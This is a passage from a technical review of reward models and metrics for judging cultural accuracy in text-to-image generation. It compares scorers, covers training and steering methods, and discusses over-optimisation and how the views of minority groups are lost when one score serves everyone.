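Its scores correlated with local people's judgments of cultural representativeness at 0.23 to 0.27 on three generators. The correlations for PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 ranged from 0.16 to 0.24 on the same images, so the extra information added little. Annotators judged how likely they would be to find such an image in their country, which isn't quite the same as judging whether the image is correct.

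AHEaD uses written checklists. Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025), in *Culture in Action*, had two language models list what people might expect to see in an activity such as a greeting or a dance in a given country. The lists cover background, clothing, objects, actions and layout. A multimodal language model then describes the generated image, and the program compares the two lists:

- Alignment is the share of expected items that appear in the image.
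- Hallucination is the share of items in the image that match nothing on the expected list.
- Exaggeration is how much more strongly the image shows stereotypes of the country than real photographs do.

The overall score, called FAITH, is the average of alignment, 1 − hallucination and 1 − exaggeration. For Qwen-Image's pictures of countries in the Global South, alignment averages 0.30, hallucination 0.56 and exaggeration 0.10, so the FAITH score is (0.30 + 0.44 + 0.90) / 3 ≈ 0.55.

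The exaggeration measure addresses a weakness of alignment scores. Malakouti and colleagues found that image-text alignment scores rose with exaggeration, while people's ratings of faithfulness fell. For example, Indonesia has a version of rock-paper-scissors called the elephant, ant, man game, and CLIPScore gave a higher score to a picture with actual elephants in it.

FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings, compared with 0.58 between the ratings of two people. InternVL3, the multimodal model that FAITH uses, reached only 0.20 when the researchers simply asked it for a rating, so the checklist more than doubled the correlation. But GPT-4o reached 0.48 without a checklist, which suggests that a strong enough model may not need one.

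| Scorer | Outside material | Correlation with people | Work for each image | Fitness as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIRe | Knowledge base and Wikipedia | 0.56 (Pearson) | Search, then a 7-billion-parameter model | Can select, but a five-point scale causes many ties |
| CultDiff-S | Reference photographs | 0.18 (Spearman) | Image encoder | Only for items with photographs |
| CuRe, single-image score | Item's category and country | 0.23 to 0.27 (Spearman) | Embedding comparison | Fast, but little better than PickScore |
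| AHEaD (FAITH) | Checklists and photographs | 0.47 (Spearman) | Description by a 14-billion-parameter model | Can select, but each activity needs a checklist |
| Cultural reward model | None | 0.53 (Pearson) | One run of a 4.4-billion-parameter model | Fast, and works on any prompt |

These scorers can't be ranked by their correlations, because each paper used its own images, annotators and question. VQAScore, for example, had a correlation of 0.43 in Chang and Chen's test but only 0.14 in the test by Malakouti and colleagues.

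The cultural reward model is the most practical for training, which may need hundreds of thousands of scores. The slower scorers could still serve as held-out measures. AHEaD suits this use particularly well because it lists what is missing or exaggerated, so a developer can see why a score changed.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

All these projects recruit annotators mainly by country. A recruitment service can check nationality, whereas cultural background is much harder to define. Chang and Chen call the country a practical unit and say that using it doesn't imply a single national culture. Still, a reward model trained on these labels learns from the judgments of the particular people who took part.

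The problem is clearest for customs that differ within a country. The benchmark for AHEaD has just one wedding activity and one funeral activity per country, although weddings in India, for example, vary widely by religion and region. Suppose 70% of a country's annotators prefer one group's form of a ceremony and 30% prefer another's. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gap between two otherwise equal images is then ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in favour of the majority. Because the majority's form scores higher every time, selection would show it to far more than 70% of users.

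Countries also share customs. CuRe assigns each item to one country and lists Sámi headwear under Finland, but the Sámi also live in Norway, Sweden and Russia. Yayavaram and colleagues avoid this problem by letting users enter any label, such as a religion, an ethnic group or a city, and scoring each label separately. An image of azulejos, a kind of painted tile, can therefore be relevant to Portugal, Brazil and Morocco at once. However, they knew only the country of each annotator, so they couldn't test whether their scores agree with human ratings for labels finer than country.

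More precise labels would require more annotators. Bayramli and colleagues had three per country, too few to represent even the main groups in each. When a prompt names a particular community, recruiting annotators from that community would help more than adding people from the country at large.

### Several correct pictures for one prompt

Chang and Chen define cultural alignment as plausibility, so an image should score well if it shows any version of the scene that people in that culture would accept. This is sensible because there is rarely a single correct picture. In Iran, for example, a family eating at home may sit at a table or on the floor around a cloth called a sofreh.

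AHEaD includes such alternatives in its checklist but counts each one as a separate item. An image with only one arrangement therefore misses part of the list, while a confused image with both could score higher on alignment. Neither would count as a hallucination. A generator trained on this score might learn to put every accepted variant into one picture. Grouping the alternatives and giving full credit for any one of them would remove that incentive.

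Pairwise training has a similar weakness. If a table and a sofreh are equally acceptable, the two images should get equal scores, but the basic Bradley-Terry loss requires one image in each pair to be labeled the winner. Chang and Chen removed close pairs to reduce noise, and those pairs may have included the best examples of two different images that are both right. A training method that allows ties, like PickScore's, could keep them.

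## Steering a generator towards cultural fit

To show that a cultural reward can steer a generator, researchers would have to use it to select images or train the generator, and then ask people from the relevant cultures to judge the results. Chang and Chen did neither. They say they did not fine-tune a generator or test whether their reward improves generated images, and they leave reinforcement learning and DPO-style training to future work.

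Chang and Chen also describe an "evaluation-to-alignment gap", in which existing cultural evaluators can find failures but are often too slow to supply training rewards. Their model mostly removes that obstacle. At 0.21 seconds per image, it could score 819,000 images, the higher estimate for MammothModa2's reinforcement learning stage, in about 48 hours on one graphics processor, while VQAScore would need about 640 hours. But they tested the model only on image pairs from different generators.

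The closest evidence comes from a study of language models and from studies that used a score to choose training photographs, trained a generator on a model's preferences, or changed a generator without any reward.

### Choosing training photographs with a score

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation*, tried to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 better at Chinese subjects. They started with 143 million captioned images from the Chinese part of a web collection, translated the captions into English by machine, and kept 300,000 pairs for fine-tuning. Because many translations were poor, they chose the pairs with a score for the translated caption:

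score = similarity to the original caption + similarity to the image + similarity to the objects detected in the image

A high score meant that the caption was accurate, whether or not the picture was a good example of Chinese culture. The score was never used to evaluate generated images.

The Challenging Cross-Cultural (C3) benchmark has 500 prompts written by GPT-4, which was asked for captions that a generator trained only on English data would probably get wrong. People rated the resulting images from 1 to 5.

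| Data used for fine-tuning | Cultural appropriateness | Objects present | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.06 |
| 300,000 random pairs | 4.22 | 4.27 | 3.65 |
| Chosen by similarity to the image (CLIP) | 4.56 | 4.66 | 3.87 |
| Chosen by similarity to the original caption (LaBSE) | 4.61 | 4.68 | 3.72 |
| Chosen by the new score | 4.71 | 4.74 | 3.92 |

More than half of the gain in cultural appropriateness came simply from training on Chinese pictures. Choosing them with an existing text-similarity score added 0.39, and the new score added another 0.10. When the pairs were random, the aesthetic rating rose almost as much as the cultural one, so the generator may have improved in general, or raters may have given better-looking images higher marks for everything.

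The scores' agreement with people did not reliably predict how useful they were for choosing training pairs. When annotators graded 500 translated captions, the overall correlation with their grades was 0.21 for the new score, 0.13 for LaBSE and −0.09 for CLIP. Yet a generator trained on pairs chosen with CLIP was almost as good as one trained on pairs chosen with LaBSE. A filter that keeps 300,000 of 143 million pairs may help just by removing the worst ones, which is much easier than ranking good images.

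### Training on a model's cultural preferences

Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, come closer to training with a cultural reward. Their method, MaPO, learns from preferred and rejected images, like Diffusion-DPO, but has no reference model. They argue that a reference model holds the generator back when the preferred images look unlike anything it normally draws. The loss for a pair is

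loss = error on preferred image − (1/β) × ln σ(φ(error on preferred image) − φ(error on rejected image))

φ(error) = (error / (e^error − 1))^β

The error here is the generator's usual denoising error. The first term trains the generator to make the preferred image, and the second trains it to have a lower error on that image than on the rejected one. Since φ lies between 0 and 1, the generator can't keep lowering the loss by widening the gap without limit, as it can with Diffusion-DPO.

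For the cultural experiment, the researchers built a set of pairs called Pick-Culture. They took prompts from Pick-a-Pic, had a language model reduce them to their core content, and generated new images with FLUX.1-schnell. Multimodal language models scored the images out of ten, and only those above five counted as good examples. The researchers then fine-tuned SDXL on increasingly large sets of pairs and used the same models to score the results. MaPO's cultural score rose each time the training set doubled. Diffusion-DPO's rose more slowly, and ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images did not improve the score.

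However, the generator mainly learned to draw people with East Asian facial features, which the paper treats as cultural representation. This changes who appears in the pictures but doesn't show that the food, dress or manners are right. The test prompts came from HPDv2, a general-purpose set, so a generator could also score well by drawing East Asian faces where nobody asked for them. The same judges helped choose the training images and graded the results, so a rising score was to be expected.

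The experiment was also easy in one respect, because SDXL could evidently already draw something close to the target. As measured by an image-similarity network, SDXL's own images were closer to the preferred ones on the cultural task than on the other two tasks for which the researchers built new pairs. The result shows that a model's preferences can shift a generator's usual output, but it gives little evidence about whether they can help with a dish or ritual that the generator almost never draws.

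### Making the generator use what it knows

Selection and most reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the generator already produces occasionally. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, argue that generators often contain more knowledge of a culture than their images suggest, and that a plain prompt does not elicit it.

CultureVQA is the share of generated images that multimodal language models match to the language of the prompt. The models look at each image and choose one of 15 languages or regions, or "unrecognisable". The measure was applied to PEA-Diffusion and AltDiffusion, two generators that accept prompts in many languages. Each prompt was in one of 15 languages and named only an object, such as a metal box. A second version of each prompt added a cultural description, as in "Italian architecture" instead of "architecture".

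Shi and colleagues also changed the generators in two ways that need no reward. They first located the layer of the text encoder that reacted most strongly to cultural descriptions. In one method, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a layer's activity into simpler parts, to find the few parts that responded to each culture, and multiplied those parts by seven during generation. In the other, they added a small module to the same layer and trained it to reproduce real photographs from the culture.

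| Method | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Object only, cultural parts amplified | 33.9% | 30.1% |
| Object only, trained module added | 36.6% | 32.7% |
| Cultural description added to the prompt | 35.6% | 44.4% |

Adding the description did about as well as changing the network on PEA-Diffusion, and far better on AltDiffusion. The amplification method also requires someone to specify which culture to amplify, so it needs no less information than adding the description does.

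There is good evidence that the researchers found the right parts. Switching them off lowered PEA-Diffusion's result with the cultural description from 35.6% to 7.7%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts lowered it only to 33.0%. In a separate study, 50 participants also gave the modified generator the highest ratings for fitting the target culture.

CultureVQA has a serious weakness as a target for steering, because it measures how easily a model can guess the culture. A metal box covered in dragons is easier to identify as Chinese than the plain one in most Chinese kitchens. Shi and colleagues had experts remove stereotyped examples from their photographs, but the measure doesn't penalise exaggeration. Amplification also has a limit on this measure. The score peaked at 35.9% when they multiplied the parts by eight, and fell to 32.6% when they multiplied them by nine.

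These figures give a rough idea of what best-of-n selection could achieve. If every object-only image from PEA-Diffusion independently had a 21.7% chance of being recognisable, a batch of four would contain at least one recognisable image 62% of the time. The real figure must be lower if some prompts succeed often and others almost never. If all four images for a prompt always succeeded or failed together, selection would not help. CulturalFrames found repeated mistakes of this kind in FLUX.1-dev, so selection may fail even when the network has the relevant knowledge.

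### Evidence from language models

How a reward model's cultural accuracy affects the behaviour of the model it steers has been easier to study in text. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark covering ten cultures. For each of its 8,576 questions, a reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate answer over three flawed ones. The best model succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

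The researchers then used the reward models to steer language models. In one experiment, they used each of 20 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers. In another, they used each of 17 reward models to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model with GRPO. They measured the results with three other multilingual tests.

Reward models that did well on CARB generally gave better results in both uses. In the GRPO experiment, CARB accuracy explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained models' scores, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark of general ability, explained less than 10%. CARB is therefore unlikely to measure only general ability. But GPT-4o helped to build CARB and also graded two of the three final tests, so part of the agreement could come from GPT-4o's preference for certain answers.

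The same study found that many reward models base their cultural scores on the wrong features of an answer. Zhang and colleagues edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture and measured how much the scores changed. Some edits replaced the central cultural fact but kept the culture's name, which should change a good model's score a lot. Others removed the culture's name, changed the language or reworded the answer, which should make little difference. The strongest models followed this pattern, but the weaker ones reacted more to the name or the wording than to the fact.

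A similar test would work for images. An editor could make two versions of the New Year meal, one with forks instead of chopsticks and one without the red lanterns on the wall. If the score drops more for the missing lanterns than for the forks, the reward model has learned what a Chinese scene tends to contain but not how people eat.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by training reward models to write down cultural criteria before choosing an answer. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 62.6% to 78.8% on CARB. But an existing method reached 75.5% after training on the same data, so most of the gain probably came from the data. Writing out criteria would also slow down the scoring of each image.

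### Four images and two scores

Suppose a developer has a general preference reward and a cultural reward, and has put their scores on a common scale. The generator makes four images for the prompt about families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year.

| Image | What it shows | General | Cultural | Equal weights | 0.7 general, 0.3 cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A beautifully lit plate of buns | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
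| B | Dumplings and chopsticks in a dull picture | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| C | Attractive dumplings with forks beside them | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| D | The right food and setting, but badly distorted hands | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.30 | −0.02 |

Image A scores highest on the general reward and image D on the cultural reward. No image beats another on both scores, so the choice depends on the weights. B wins with equal weights, and C wins with 0.7 on the general reward and 0.3 on the cultural reward. D wins when the general reward has less than 20% of the weight, B between 20% and about 54%, C between about 54% and about 77%, and A above that.

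The weights therefore set how much cultural accuracy a user should give up for a better-looking picture. Neither reward model can be used to determine the right trade-off, because neither was trained on judgments from people who had to make it. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. If the general scores had been twice as large, selection with equal weights would have returned C instead of B.

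In training, GRPO with equal weights would instead give advantages of −1.27 to A, 1.12 to B, 0.82 to C and −0.67 to D. The generator would learn to make more images like B and C and fewer like D, even though D has the best cultural score. That is sensible if the distorted hands caused D's negative advantage, but the update also makes D's correct setting less likely. The generator would need many other groups, in which correct settings appear with normal hands, to learn which part of the picture lowered the reward.

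### What an over-optimised cultural score might produce

No experiment described here has strongly optimized a generator for a cultural reward, so we can only predict how it might fail. The most likely failure is a picture crowded with cultural emblems, such as lanterns on every wall, a flag in the corner and traditional dress at an ordinary breakfast.

This could happen because emblems are reliable clues in the training data. If people preferred images with traditional dress for prompts about weddings and festivals, the reward model may learn to reward such dress in general, even for prompts about a business greeting. Chang and Chen's reward could add to the effect because, in its published formula, the score is a weighted average over patches of the image. Suppose lantern patches score 2.0, all other patches score 0.5 and the weights are equal. An image with lanterns in 20% of its patches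 scores 0.8, and one with lanterns in 60% scores 1.4.

Existing evidence supports this. Alignment scores were higher for exaggerated images in the tests by Malakouti and colleagues, and the weaker reward models on CARB were too sensitive to cultural labels. However, Chang and Chen's model is instructed to penalise generic stereotypes, and its training labels come from local people, who may have marked exaggerated images down. That protects only against the kinds of exaggeration that appeared in the training images, and a heavily optimised generator could produce others.

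A generator could also converge on one acceptable picture for each country. Suppose two ways of serving a family meal are equally common in the reference model's images, but the reward is 0.5 higher for one of them. With β = 0.1, the ideal fine-tuned generator would show the higher-scoring way 99.3% of the time.

Best-of-n selection offers a simple test. Researchers could use the cultural reward to select the highest-scoring image from batches of 4, 16, 64 and 256, then ask local people to compare the selected images with unselected ones. The prediction is that at large n, people's preference for the selected images will stop growing or fall, while the number of emblems per image keeps rising. If preference keeps growing and the number of emblems doesn't rise, the prediction is wrong, at least for selection. With 400 comparisons per country for each batch size, the standard error of each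 preference rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points. Ten countries and four batch sizes would need 16,000 comparisons, about one and a half times the number of ratings in CulturalFrames. Fine-tuning would need a separate test that also measures diversity.

### When one score has to serve everyone

A perfectly trained reward would still have a problem when people disagree. If 90% of annotators prefer one image to another, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is

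ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2

in favour of the majority's choice, however strongly the other 10% object. The gap is the same whether the dissenters differ from pair to pair or always belong to one community. Records of who gave each label could separate those two cases, but the score itself discards the information.

Steering then widens the difference. Suppose half of a generator's images show the majority's form of a ceremony and half the minority's, and nothing else affects the score. Best-of-4 selection returns the majority's form 94% of the time, and best-of-64 practically always. The effect of fine-tuning depends on β. At β = 1, the ideal generator shows the two forms in a ratio of 9 to 1, which happens to match the votes. The ratio rises to 81 to 1 at β = 0.5 and to about 3.5 billion to 1 at β = 0.1.

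Matching the votes is only slightly better for the minority, whose members would see their own form one time in ten, and it is worse on average. If users ask in the same proportions as the annotators, a generator that matches the votes gives people the form they prefer on 82% of requests (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while one that always shows the majority's form does so on 90%. A developer who looks only at average satisfaction would therefore drop the minority's form. Reaching 100% requires information beyond the prompt about which form each user wants.

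| Kind of reward | What it needs besides prompt and image | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Nothing | Minority preferences disappear |
| Separate for each group | The user's choice of group | Too little data for small groups |
| Conditional | A description of the group or setting | The description may trigger stereotypes |
| Personalised | The user's own choices | New users have no history |

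Separate rewards are the simplest to understand, but they divide the data. Chang and Chen had roughly 230 training pairs per country, and splitting those by religion or region would leave a few dozen per group. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Starting from a base model already trained on images might reduce the number needed, though probably not to a few dozen.

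A conditional reward is one model that also receives a description, such as "a Sikh wedding in Canada". It can learn what a well-drawn hand looks like from everyone's data, and needs group-specific data only where groups differ. Chang and Chen's model already puts an instruction in front of every prompt, so adding such a description would be a small change. Collecting labels with that information attached would be harder. The CARB results are also a reason for caution, because a model that has learned to react to cultural labels will react to this description too.

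A personalised reward doesn't require naming a group. In its simplest form, it keeps a few shared scores and learns how much weight each user gives them. With the four New Year images, for example, picking C would imply that a user gives the general score between 54% and 77% of the weight, and later choices would narrow the range. Adjusting the weights can't help if none of the shared scores measures what the user cares about, so a personalised reward still depends on annotators who know the custom in question.

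All of these rewards are easier to use for selection than for training, because a selection program can use a different reward for each request. Fine-tuning on a single group's reward changes the generator for everyone. To serve several groups after training, the generator would have to be trained with the same description that the reward receives, so that it could learn to respond differently to each group.

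### Expanding the prompt instead

A developer can also skip the reward and use prompt expansion, in which a language model adds unstated details to the prompt before the generator runs. For the New Year prompt, it might add chopsticks, a shared table and several generations of one family. This makes implicit expectations explicit, and generators and ordinary alignment scores are built to handle explicit ones. The language model writes one short piece of text per request, the generator stays unchanged, and the user can read and correct the details.

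Shi and colleagues' results are encouraging for this approach, since adding only a cultural description raised the share of recognisable images by 14 percentage points on one generator and 21 on the other. But recognisable images aren't necessarily correct, and a phrase like "in Chinese style" may bring out the same emblems that an over-optimised reward would. Naming specific details, such as chopsticks, seems safer than using a general label.

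Prompt expansion fails when the generator can't draw what the prompt describes. The New Year prompt named dumplings, and the generator still drew buns. Describing a dumpling's shape might help, but a generator trained on few images of the dish needs better training data, as in the C3 experiment. The language model can also be wrong about a custom, or add the same majority version every time.

Expansion and selection could work well together. A program could write four different expansions of one prompt, for example one with an Iranian family at a table and another with the family around a sofreh on the floor, and generate an image from each. A cultural reward would then score four distinct images instead of four nearly identical ones. It might still always give the same kind of scene the highest score, so for customs that vary within a country, it would be better to show the user several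 images than only the top-scoring one.

Any test of a cultural reward should include a baseline of images generated from expanded prompts without selection. If local people like those images as much as the ones the reward selects from the original prompt, the developer can avoid training a reward model and generating extra images. The reward would then be useful only if it reduced the errors that remain after expansion, such as showing a dish with the wrong ingredients when the prompt names it correctly.
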